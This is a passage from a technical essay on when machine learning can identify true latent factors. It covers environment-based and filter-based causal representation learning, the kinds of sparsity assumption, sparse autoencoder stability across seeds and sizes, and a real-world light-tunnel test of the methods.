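Even if a corpus contains suitable interventions, the learner must know which items belong to the same environment, meaning the same experimental condition, though it doesn't need to be told what each intervention changed. Pooling the environments produces a single distribution, which brings back the original ambiguity. In the earlier example, pooling equal numbers of ordinary and experimental texts gives a correlation of 0.4 between audience and formality, which a single causal model can explain without any experiment.

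A crawl usually records addresses and dates, which may be enough to separate the texts before and after a policy change. It rarely records experimental conditions, such as which version of a headline a newspaper showed to a random half of its readers. Common preparation steps remove more evidence of interventions. The Wikipedia files that developers use for pretraining typically contain only the current version of each article. Developers also remove near-duplicates, such as a second version of a text that differs from the first in one factor. Some collections of computer code, however, keep each file before and after a change.

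The training objective would also have to use the pairing. Brehmer and colleagues train a model in which unchanged factors keep the same underlying noise in both versions. A language model trained on a document containing both versions can learn to predict one from the other, as with translations, but its loss doesn't require the edit to change only one coordinate.

### Environments in which everything changes

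If clean experiments are rare, ordinary differences between sources might replace them. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) allows all the mechanisms to differ between environments, as long as the causal graph and the mixing function stay the same. In a linear model with d factors, d environments are enough if the strengths of the causal links vary in sufficiently different ways and the noise is non-Gaussian. Changing many mechanisms at once helps here, because with soft interventions on one factor at a time, some graphs require a number of interventions proportional to d², on the order of a million for 1,000 factors.

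The learner recovers the whole graph but not every factor. A factor can stay mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly influences everything the factor directly influences. Suppose audience affects formality and formality affects sentence length. If audience affects sentence length only through formality, the theorem guarantees that the learner can separate formality from audience. If audience also affects sentence length directly, perhaps because an audience of judges tolerates longer sentences, formality may stay mixed with audience. A factor that influences nothing else can stay mixed with all of its direct causes.

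Jin and Syrgkanis prove that no algorithm can remove this ambiguity in their setting. Their algorithm recovered the graph in about 80% of simulated models with five to ten factors. Its estimates were accurate up to the predicted mixing, but the error against the true factor was much larger for factors that could mix with their causes.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any smooth, invertible mixing function. It assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and that these functions are not linear in every environment. The ambiguity is the same, but its consequences are worse because formality and audience may now be combined nonlinearly. A linear probe can still separate them in the linear model but may fail here.

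The number of environments also rises, because the proof needs a stronger form of the variability condition. The minimum is

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1,

where n is the number of factors, E the number of pairs that remain dependent given all the other factors, T the number of triangles that such pairs form, and S the number of factors that influence no others. Audience and formality alone would need eight environments. A thousand factors, each directly dependent on ten others, would need more than 18,000. A crawl has that many websites, but the sites would have to vary independently in all these ways, and the simulations that Ng, Xie and colleagues ran had only three factors.

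### Filtering instead of intervening

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, aim to recover a few chosen concepts rather than all the true factors and their causal relations. They use filtered datasets, which are much easier to collect than experimental data. A concept is a direction c in some latent space, and c·z is its level in an item with latent vector z. The space and its coordinates need not be the ones that generated the data.

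If p(z) is the density in an unfiltered collection, a filter for level b produces a new density, called a concept conditional:

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(c·z − b)²/2σ²).

The filter keeps items near level b most often, and σ sets how strict it is. Dividing the density of filtered items by that of unfiltered items cancels p(z), so the factors can depend on one another in any way. The logarithm of the ratio is a quadratic function of c·z alone, and the learner can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish filtered from unfiltered items.

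To recover n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 1 concept conditionals and the unfiltered collection. This number doesn't depend on how many other factors exist, so five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions require at least seven datasets. The filters must use sufficiently varied levels and combinations of concepts, and no two concepts may always occur together in them. Under these conditions, the learner recovers the level of each concept up to scale and a constant shift. In simulations with four concepts, eight latent dimensions and nonlinear mixing, the method reached an R² of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.87.

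Concepts recovered with a filter lose their causal meaning. The recovered quantity is whatever the filter responded to. If annotators judge legal vocabulary as formal even in a casual message, the recovered "formality" partly measures whether a text is about law. The theorem also can't be used to predict what would happen if an author wrote more formally.

Real filters may not have the Gaussian form that Rajendran and colleagues' theorem assumes, either. A collection of formal texts usually includes everything above some threshold of formality, not mainly texts near one level. They expect similar results for other filters. Most importantly, the theorem applies to a learner that compares the filtered datasets, which ordinary next-token prediction does not do.

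Image–text training comes closer, because a caption such as "a red flower" acts as a rough filter on images. Rajendran and colleagues therefore examined two CLIP models with different architectures, using rendered scenes with six known factors. For each factor, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish every pair of values, averaged the classifiers' directions, and scored new images by how far they lay along the average direction. For shape, the mean scores in one model were 8.2 for cubes, 2.9 for cylinders, −3.6 for balls and −11.8 for ellipsoids, with little overlap between neighbouring shapes.

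The other factors fitted less neatly. For the orientation of the scene, the score depended on the size of the angle but hardly on its sign, so it distinguished a straight view from a turned one but not left from right. Hue also did not follow a single line, which makes sense for a colour wheel. The researchers then compared the scores that the two models gave to the same images:

| Factor | Correlation between the two models |
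|---|---|
| Object shape | 0.95 |
| Floor hue | 0.86 |
| Object hue | 0.86 |
| Wall hue | 0.83 |
| Scene orientation | −0.70 |
| Object scale | 0.53 |

The minus sign for orientation does not matter, because the direction of each axis is arbitrary. The low value for scale is puzzling, because the reported average scores for each size change almost in step in the two models. Together with the reported spreads, these averages imply a correlation of about 0.8 or more.

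*From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* cautions that these results do not explain CLIP's behaviour, since its training objective does not match the theorem. The agreement also has a simpler explanation. The researchers used the true labels to find each direction, so if a linear classifier can recover shape from two models, their scores for shape will be correlated, whether or not their training data contained suitable filters. The experiment is evidence that CLIP represents some factors approximately linearly, but it doesn't test whether captions supplied the concept conditionals the theorem requires.

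## Sparsity: three different assumptions under one name

Sparsity is the remaining candidate in premise 2 for the extra structure that a corpus might supply. It looks cheap, because some theorems based on it need no labels, pairs or experiments. But theorists use the word for three different assumptions:

- Sparse activity: only a few of the many factors are active in any one sample.
- Structural sparsity: each factor influences only some of the observed variables, such as pixels.
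- Sparse change: only a few factors change from one observation or environment to the next.

None of these implies the others. A photograph of a harbour contains only a few of the kinds of object in the world, so activity is sparse. But the light affects every pixel, so its effects are not sparse. If the next photograph in the corpus shows a wedding, almost everything changes between the two, so the changes are not sparse either.

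### Few factors active at once

Dictionary learning, a family of methods from signal processing, assumes that each data point x equals Gc. The vector c lists the strengths of d factors, at most s of which are nonzero, and each column of the matrix G is the direction that one factor adds to the data. The model can have more factors than observed dimensions. In that case, no linear map can recover every c from x, but sparsity can still make the factors recoverable.

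*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general criterion for when this works. A transformation of the factors goes undetected only if the transformed factors still satisfy the assumptions about factors and the mixing function that compensates for the change still satisfies the assumptions about mixing. Rotating two independent Gaussians meets both conditions under linear mixing. If only one factor is active at a time, a 45-degree rotation fails the first condition because it turns one active factor into two.

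From this framework they derive a classical result. The factors are identifiable up to order and scale under these conditions:

- The mixing is linear and free of noise.
- Every combination of up to s factors occurs, with freely varying strengths.
- The spark of G, meaning the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2s.

Under the spark condition, two different codes cannot give the same data, because their difference would combine at most 2s columns of G into zero, which the condition rules out. Take three factors in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Any two are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. With one factor active at a time, the condition holds because 3 is greater than 2, and the data fall on three lines that a learner can find. With two active, the condition fails because the spark would have to exceed 4. The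 data then fill the plane, and the point (1, 1) could come from the third factor alone or from the other two together.

The proof compares two solutions that fit the same data.

1. Both mixing matrices are one-to-one on sparse codes, so a linear map T takes one solution's codes to the other's.
2. T never produces more than s active factors. It therefore takes each subspace spanned by s axes to another subspace spanned by s axes.
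3. Each axis is the intersection of all such subspaces that contain it, so T takes axes to axes. Every learned factor is then one true factor times a constant.

Topics and objects fit the assumption of sparse activity well. Most web pages have nothing to do with sailing, and most photographs contain no giraffe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts from a sample of the Pile, a large text corpus. They follow the usual long-tailed distribution, with a few very common tokens and a great many rare ones.

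The long tail also means we can't expect a corpus to contain every combination of factors. With 16,384 factors and 32 active at a time, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations, and a corpus of trillions of tokens contains almost none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

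Other factors are always present, such as lighting and camera angle in photographs, or syntax and register in sentences. They could take up some of the s places in every sample, but the theorem also requires samples in which they are inactive. Splitting register into "formal" and "informal" would usually leave only one of them active, but the theorem also requires samples in which both are active, and those would be very rare. Recovery may still be possible in such cases, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

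The linear mixing assumption is even further from real data. A cup in front of a plate hides part of the plate, so the photograph isn't the sum of a cup picture and a plate picture. Text is made of discrete words, which can't be added together either. So the theorem doesn't apply to pixels or words, even though few topics and objects are active in each sample.

### Few observed variables for each factor

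Structural sparsity allows nonlinear mixing. In *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, Zheng and colleagues describe it with a table of which factors influence which observed variables. For each factor, some set of observed variables must have only that factor in common. The factors must also be independent, and the learned model may use no more links between factors and observed variables than the true process does. Under some further conditions on how the influences vary, the factors are identifiable up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each.

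Their example is medical, and a linear version of it makes the links between factors and measurements easy to count. Suppose heart rate depends on cardiovascular health z₁, glucose on metabolic health z₂, and blood pressure on the sum z₁ + z₂, which makes four links. If a learner rotates the factors by 45 degrees, heart rate and glucose each depend on both new factors and blood pressure depends on one, which makes five. A preference for fewer links therefore rules out the rotation. The pair z₁ and z₁ + z₂ would also need only four links, but these two variables aren't independent.

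Heart rate is an anchor feature here, an observed variable that depends on only one factor. Anchors make the condition easy to meet, but it can hold without them. For example, if one variable depends on factors 1 and 2, another on factors 1 and 3, and a third on factors 2 and 3, each pair of variables shares exactly one factor.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the condition generally holds when there are more observed variables than factors, and that researchers can add measurements if it doesn't. A doctor can order another blood test, but increasing a camera's resolution adds pixels that depend on the same factors as their neighbours.

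Pixels rarely depend on only a few factors. A mug covers a small part of any one photograph, but the table records a link if the factor can influence the pixel under at least one setting of the factors. Since the mug could be anywhere, its position is linked to every pixel. Lighting also affects every pixel, so no set of pixels has only the mug's colour in common. A factor that affects every pixel therefore prevents the theorem from isolating any other factor, although that factor may itself be isolated. Carefully aligned portraits come closer to meeting the condition, because the mouth is always in roughly the same place, but lighting still affects every pixel.

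Some theorems about images use a stricter form of the assumption. As Zheng and colleagues explain in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, these theorems assume that objects don't hide one another, so each pixel depends on only one object. They concern the recovery of objects as groups of pixels and don't cover abstract concepts such as lighting and style.

In text, the tenth word of a page can depend on every factor, including topic, tense and register. Word counts are better candidates for anchors than word positions. For example, "goalkeeper" mostly appears in texts about a few sports, but its count also depends on the language of the text and on whether the writer prefers "goalie". Word counts also lose word order, and because they are whole numbers, they don't have the derivatives that the proof uses. Ordinary pretraining doesn't penalise links between factors and words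 or pixels, so premise 3 would fail even if the data had the right structure.

### Few changes at a time

Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem for factors in a box, discussed earlier, uses sparse change. In a simple form of the assumption, the next value z̃ of the factors has a density proportional to

exp(−λ Σ |z̃ᵢ − zᵢ|).

Most changes are then small, and large ones are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance. At the optimum, the network preserves the sum of absolute changes, up to scale. If an object moves by one unit while the light stays the same, the change is (1, 0) and the sum is 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the change is about (0.71, 0.71) and the sum is 1.41, so the rotation is detectable. With Gaussian changes, the network would preserve the sum of squares, which is 1 in both cases. Preserving the sum of absolute changes determines the latent variables up to order,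 sign, scale and a constant shift.

Klindt, Schott and colleagues made an early attempt to find this pattern in real footage in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2021). They followed objects in natural videos and found that changes were typically small, with occasional large jumps. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that a loss suited to such changes did better on pedestrian outlines. This supports the assumption for position and size, which are nearly all that varies in an outline.

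Even if each factor jumps only occasionally, many factors can jump at once. When a camera pans, every object in the picture moves. As a person walks towards the camera, their size and vertical position in the picture both change. A cut to a new scene changes nearly everything. The density above treats changes in different factors as independent, so it describes these events badly.

Image collections in random order contain no successive observations. The crops used in contrastive learning are a poor substitute because they change many factors at once.

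In running text, the topic, tense and register often stay the same from one sentence to the next while the action changes. But the theorem requires a single sentence to determine all of these factors, and a sentence may not do so. A new section can also change several of them at once. Next-token prediction rewards a model for using what stays the same, but its loss contains no term that favours a representation in which few coordinates change.

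Differences between environments are seldom sparse either. Ideally, environments would differ by an intervention on a single factor, but websites usually differ in many factors at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now look for sparse activity inside trained networks instead of in the data. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, meaning the numbers that the larger network computes at some layer. It turns each activation vector a into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds a as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each feature. A common training loss is

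‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where â is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and a larger λ makes the features sparser. Another version, the TopK autoencoder, simply keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

Sparse autoencoders do dictionary learning on activations instead of images or sounds. They impose sparse activity on whatever activations they receive, so finding sparse features is no evidence that the world has few active factors. Even a unique sparse description of the activations would describe only the network. To draw conclusions about the true factors, we must also assume that the activations are a sparse linear function of those factors, which is close to what the identifiability argument is supposed to establish. And since researchers train the autoencoders after pretraining, the autoencoders' sparsity can't explain why the network learned concepts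 during pretraining.

Squires and Ravikumar's framework gives conditions under which the features would be unique. Ordinary autoencoders have a linear decoder (the part that rebuilds the activations) and at least approximately sparse features, but their training doesn't enforce the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. Computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large matrices, so they recommend a lower bound based on how nearly perpendicular the decoder's directions are.

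This bound seems to be of little use at realistic sizes. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. With 80 active features, μ would have to be below 1/159, or about 0.006, for the bound to exceed 160. But among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the small language model Pythia-160M, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. The check therefore fails for every autoencoder of this size, whether or not its features are unique.

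A matrix with random entries almost always has a spark of 769 in 768 dimensions, so the spark condition is probably not the main obstacle. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, but real autoencoders leave an error. Squires and Ravikumar list misspecified models among the problems that their theory doesn't yet address.

### Changing only the random seed

If the optimal features were unique and training found them, two autoencoders trained on the same activations would learn the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two TopK autoencoders of 32,768 features each. They trained both on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, using 8 billion tokens of text, and varied only the random starting weights.

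Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which rebuilds its contribution. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

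Some of these unshared features have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other autoencoder responded to short pieces of text inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function's many local optima, and they recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a universal list.

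Song and colleagues reply that much better agreement is possible. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on another layer of Pythia-160M and chose the settings that gave the most consistent features. TopK autoencoders reached an MCC of 0.80, measured as the mean absolute cosine between paired decoder directions. This number isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because it averages over all pairs and doesn't take the encoder into account. But about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so the difference in scoring doesn't explain all of the improvement.

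Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the penalty Σ|fᵢ| were steadier than TopK ones, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the steadiest. The two studies used different layers, sizes and methods of choosing settings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Agreement between runs also depends on how common a feature is. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51, and the most frequent ones 0.96. The long tail of rare features makes sparse activity plausible, but autoencoders recover the rarest features least reliably.

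Disagreement between runs doesn't show that the activations lack a sparse structure. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data in which sparse activity held exactly and they knew the true directions:

| True features | Features in the TopK autoencoder | Match with the true directions | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
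| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 features for 80 true ones, each run found the true directions almost perfectly, but the spare features differed between runs. Runs with too few features left out or merged some of the true ones, and nobody knows the right number of features for a language model.

In the synthetic experiments, 50,000 samples were enough, although the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues cite relies on 940,800 for 16 features with three active at a time. An ordinary autoencoder, without TopK, reached a match of only 0.63 on the same data. This is hardly better than chance, since unrelated random directions in the experiment's eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6 after the best pairing.

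Too little training data can also cause disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference well before the features matched, so two autoencoders can reconstruct activations about equally well from different features.

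Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data, features will match across runs if the runs share the same objective, their samples represent the same population, training finds the optimum and the optimal features are unique. A mismatch means that at least one of these conditions fails or that there is too little data, but it doesn't show which. They also describe a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) that seed-dependent features cluster in subspaces that different runs reproduce. The runs would then recover the same subspace but different axes within it, much like the rotated Gaussians.

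Agreement would not be evidence of sparsity either. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, normally gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, however many factors are active.

### Are the features basic units?

Some researchers hope that larger autoencoders will eventually find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Eight, with 768 to 98,304 features, used activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, and two used activations from Gemma 2 2B.

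"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve it, so the smaller one had been missing information. An autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 such features when compared with one that had 768. Its other features overlapped with features in the smaller autoencoder and made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced the ones they overlapped with.

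Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first to find out whether features can be divided further. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and described each direction with about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may contain something the parts don't capture.

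Leask and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty itself creates compound features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine compound features such as "blue square" need only one active at a time, so a penalty on activity favours the nine, although colour and shape seem more basic.

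*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the idea that basic features exist. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, whose directions keep sparse combinations well apart. If every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer features active at a time. A shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many at once. The coloured shapes don't contradict this theorem, because each shape has exactly one colour at a fixed strength, so the strengths don't vary enough.

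Real autoencoders have fewer features than the full list, so Peng and colleagues also prove that smaller autoencoders should recover the most common features first. They tested this on two text embedding models, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoders matched a direction in every larger autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some broad features, such as the one for words starting with "a", became harder to find as the autoencoder grew, then returned at larger sizes.

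These results are good evidence that some features don't depend on the size of the autoencoder. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or only 2% of those in the largest autoencoder, so the test says little about the rest. Nested features also remain partly ambiguous. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, then

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

for any λ ≥ 0, where z₁ and a₁ are the strength and direction of "animal", and z₂ and a₂ those of "dog". Both sides use the same number of features and activate them on the same texts, but the direction for "dog" differs. An autoencoder can thus find when the concept occurs without finding a unique direction for it.

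The guarantee for common features also weakens when feature frequencies have a long tail. It covers a feature only if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features too rare to fit in the autoencoder. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed grows with the square root of the autoencoder's size, so quadrupling the size only doubles that number. If frequencies fall off like 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, the number no longer grows with size in this way. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and present them as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

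## The assumed generating process: noise, lost information and correlated concepts

The argument about pretraining needs only one of side information, views, interventions or sparsity. But it needs every part of premise 1, because nearly all the theorems assume a fixed number of true factors, a smooth, invertible mixing function without noise, and factors that can take every combination of values.

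Even assuming a fixed number of factors causes problems. A photograph of an empty beach has no factor for anyone's posture, while a photograph of a choir may have forty, with no rule for which singer is listed first. Giving every photograph forty posture factors and ignoring those of absent people would make the mixing function non-invertible, because changing an ignored factor would not change the pixels.

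### Information that never reaches the data

An invertible mixing function always maps different settings of the factors to different observations, but different scenes can produce the same photograph. If a teapot hides a spoon, the photograph looks the same wherever the spoon lies behind it. A toy car near the lens can look just like a real car further away, unless something else in the picture gives the scale. More data doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the image.

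A network can still use other photographs of tables to guess where the spoon is, but it then represents a range of likely positions instead of the true one. Nelson and colleagues' definition of structural identifiability allows for noise by taking u(x) to be the setting of the factors that makes the observation x most likely, and it requires this setting to be unique. Every position behind the teapot makes the photograph equally likely, so there is no u(x) to recover.

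Text often leaves out what the writer meant. Suppose a colleague writes "Great, another meeting", and the context makes irony 60% likely and sincerity 40% likely. The theorem by Liu and colleagues allows for some lost information, but only if its error term ε approaches zero. This term is the total probability of all configurations of the concepts except the most likely one. If the next token gives no further evidence about the tone, no configuration can have a probability above 0.6, so ε is at least 0.4.

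Uncertainty about other concepts raises ε further. If 20 concepts were each 99% certain and their uncertainties were independent, the most likely configuration would have a probability of 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, which gives ε ≈ 0.18. With 1,000 such concepts, ε would be above 0.9999. So a theorem that needs near-certainty about every concept at once becomes harder to apply as the number of concepts grows, even if each concept is fairly clear.

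A good language model should be unsure about the colleague's tone, and its representation may well encode the 60%. But the theorem doesn't explain how, because its proof drops terms that vanish only as ε goes to zero.

### Combinations that never occur

Many of the theorems assume that the factors are independent, at least within each source or class. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) point out in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* that if independent factors have limited ranges, their possible settings fill a box. Real concepts leave parts of the box empty. For example, no landscape has both a midday sun and a starry sky, and no animal has hooves but no legs.

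Some theorems allow factors to depend on one another but still assume that almost no combination of their values is impossible. For example, the multi-view theorem by Yao and colleagues allows any smooth distribution of the factors whose density is positive almost everywhere. Under this assumption, unusual combinations cause problems in finite samples but not in theory, because unlimited data contains them all.

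Gaps between the possible settings can be worse than correlations. Suppose a collection of photographs contains indoor and outdoor scenes with nothing in between, and position and lighting vary within each group. A false solution could use the true factors for the indoor scenes but swap position with lighting for the outdoor ones. The swap would cause no discontinuity because there are no intermediate photographs. Each group on its own would look perfectly disentangled, but a linear probe that reads lighting indoors would read position outdoors.

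The proof for auxiliary variables rules out this kind of switch only within a connected region. Buchholz and Schölkopf also require the possible settings to form one connected region, and they state that their result does not cover separate regions. Separate regions are common with discrete concepts such as kinds of animal, because no animal is halfway between a horse and a beetle.

One response is to put the conditions on the mixing function instead. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) derives identifiability from how the factors act on the data, so its results hold for a broad range of factor distributions. One condition it covers, which Gresele and colleagues proposed earlier, is that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions. Rain and umbrellas could then be identified as separate factors however often they appear together, provided that each changes the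 pixels in its own way. They may not meet this condition, since rain also changes how an umbrella looks.

### More than one good description

Two sets of factors can be equally good by the theorems' own standard. For example, suppose an object's red, green and blue levels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a common colour model, brightness is the largest of the three levels, and saturation is the difference between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest. Hue depends on the order of the three colours and on where the middle level lies between the other two.

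1. Given the largest level, the other two are independent and uniform between zero and that level. Their ratios to it have the same distribution whatever its value, so saturation is independent of brightness.
2. Given the largest and smallest levels, the middle one is uniform between them, and all six orders of the colours are equally likely. Hue is therefore independent of both brightness and saturation.

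Hue, saturation and brightness are therefore independent too, so a method can't use independence to choose between the two descriptions. Reordering and rescaling can't turn one into the other, because hue depends on all three levels. The conversion has kinks where two levels are equal, so a theorem about smooth functions could exclude it, but the rotation by Locatello and colleagues provides smooth alternatives.

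Extra structure in the data could favour one description over the other. Differences in white balance between cameras change the red and blue levels separately, which supports the first description, while photo filters that change only saturation support the second. Which factors count as true would then depend on the corpus, rather than on which factors people have words for. A corpus with both kinds of variation might not satisfy the theorem's assumptions under either description.

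Political texts raise the same problem. One could place writers on an economic and a social axis, or on two axes that measure the sum and difference of their positions on the first two. Political scientists may find one pair more useful, but the other pair could still have generated the texts.

These examples raise the question of whether a single true set of factors exists. Nelson and colleagues trace structural identifiability back to econometrics, where the definition assumes a true model, and note that this conflicts with the statisticians' saying that all models are wrong. The true factors of a rendered image are the numbers that someone typed into the renderer. A photograph comes from light and matter, and "the lighting" is already a summary of a great many light rays. Nobody knows whether a writer's brain contains a variable for formality. If several summaries work equally well, "the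 network recovered the true factors" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one of them.

### A test in a light tunnel

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used real images whose factors they controlled. Their apparatus is a long chamber with red, green and blue LEDs at one end, a camera, several light sensors, and two polarising filters on rotating frames. The five factors are the brightness of each colour and the angles of the two filters, θ₁ and θ₂.

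The LED settings affect the pixels almost linearly until the camera overexposes. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, because even crossed filters let some light through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames create a halo that reveals each angle. Different settings therefore give different images. A network trained with the true settings as labels could recover all five factors from new images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

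The noise comes from the LEDs, whose flicker (2,000 times a second) interacts with the camera in a complicated way, and from the camera's own measurement noise. The strength of both depends on the filter angles, so this isn't the additive noise that some theorems allow.

Gamella and colleagues tested methods from three families. They chose the distribution of the factors to match each method's assumptions, so the real mixing function was the only mismatch. They then repeated each test with a noise-free simulator that uses a small neural network to produce realistic images from the same settings.

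The first method uses interventions on one factor at a time. The researchers collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, one without interventions and one for each of the five factors. The method did fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where five random starts led to very different causal graphs.

The second method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence in which factors change over time. It received 80,000 training images and a record of which factor, if any, the researchers had reset at each step. On both kinds of image, its coordinates for a factor predicted that factor poorly, and some predicted a different factor much better.

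| Method | Measure | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Interventions | Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Average R² for the matching factor | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for a different factor | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The third method, by Yao and colleagues, recovers what several views share. One view was the camera image, which depends on all five factors. A second combined the LEDs' electric current with readings from light sensors in front of the filters, so it depended only on the three colours. The last two were sensor readings of the two angles.

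The method recovered the colours from the first two views, even though different colour settings can give similar readings in the second view, which violates invertibility. It failed to recover either angle when it compared the image with an angle reading, although that reading matches the true angle almost perfectly. The part of the model that processed angle readings learned them correctly, but the part that processed images did not learn the angles. Results on simulated images were similar, so noise doesn't explain the failure. For this method, how a factor appears in the image mattered more than whether the invertibility assumption held.

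Gamella and colleagues attribute only the interventional method's failure to the real mixing function. The tunnel differs from the simulator mainly in its noise, which they suggest may keep the method from detecting the interventions. The simulator's network may also simplify the images in other ways, so adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test this explanation more directly. For the other two methods, they can't rule out that the architecture or the amount of data caused the failures, although they searched over many settings, reproduced earlier experiments and consulted the developers of two of the methods.

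The causal relations between the factors were also artificial, so the test doesn't show whether real factors satisfy the theorems' causal assumptions. A method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complicated ones, but a method that succeeds in it could still fail in those.

None of these methods is ordinary pretraining, and the tunnel has only five factors. But the test shows that a method can fail to recover the factors even when the data contains all the information about them and comes from well-designed interventions, and the method was built for such data.

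### When small violations do little harm

An exact theorem says nothing about a mixing function that is only nearly right, but some theorems have approximate versions. The best-developed case starts from a result by Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*. They assume independent, non-Gaussian factors and a mixing function that is a local isometry, meaning that small steps of equal length in the factors always change the data by equal distances. As Buchholz and Schölkopf present it, the proof has two steps:

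1. Suppose two local isometries fit the same data. Going from one set of factors to the data and back to the other set also preserves small distances. On a connected region, only rotations, reflections and shifts do this.
2. Linear ICA then finds the individual factors, because they are independent and non-Gaussian.

Buchholz and Schölkopf extend this result to mixing functions that are close to local isometries. At each setting of the factors, they measure how far the mixing function's derivative, which is a matrix, is from the nearest rotation. If it stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks another by 10%, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. They combine these distances over all settings, for the mixing function and its inverse, into a number Θ. If Θ is small enough, a suitable method achieves

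MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where C doesn't depend on the mixing function. Halving Θ therefore reduces the guaranteed loss to a quarter.

The rotation cannot drift so far from place to place that a coordinate for lighting gradually becomes one for position. This follows from a theorem in the study of elastic materials. If every small piece of a solid body has kept nearly its original shape, the whole body has moved almost rigidly.

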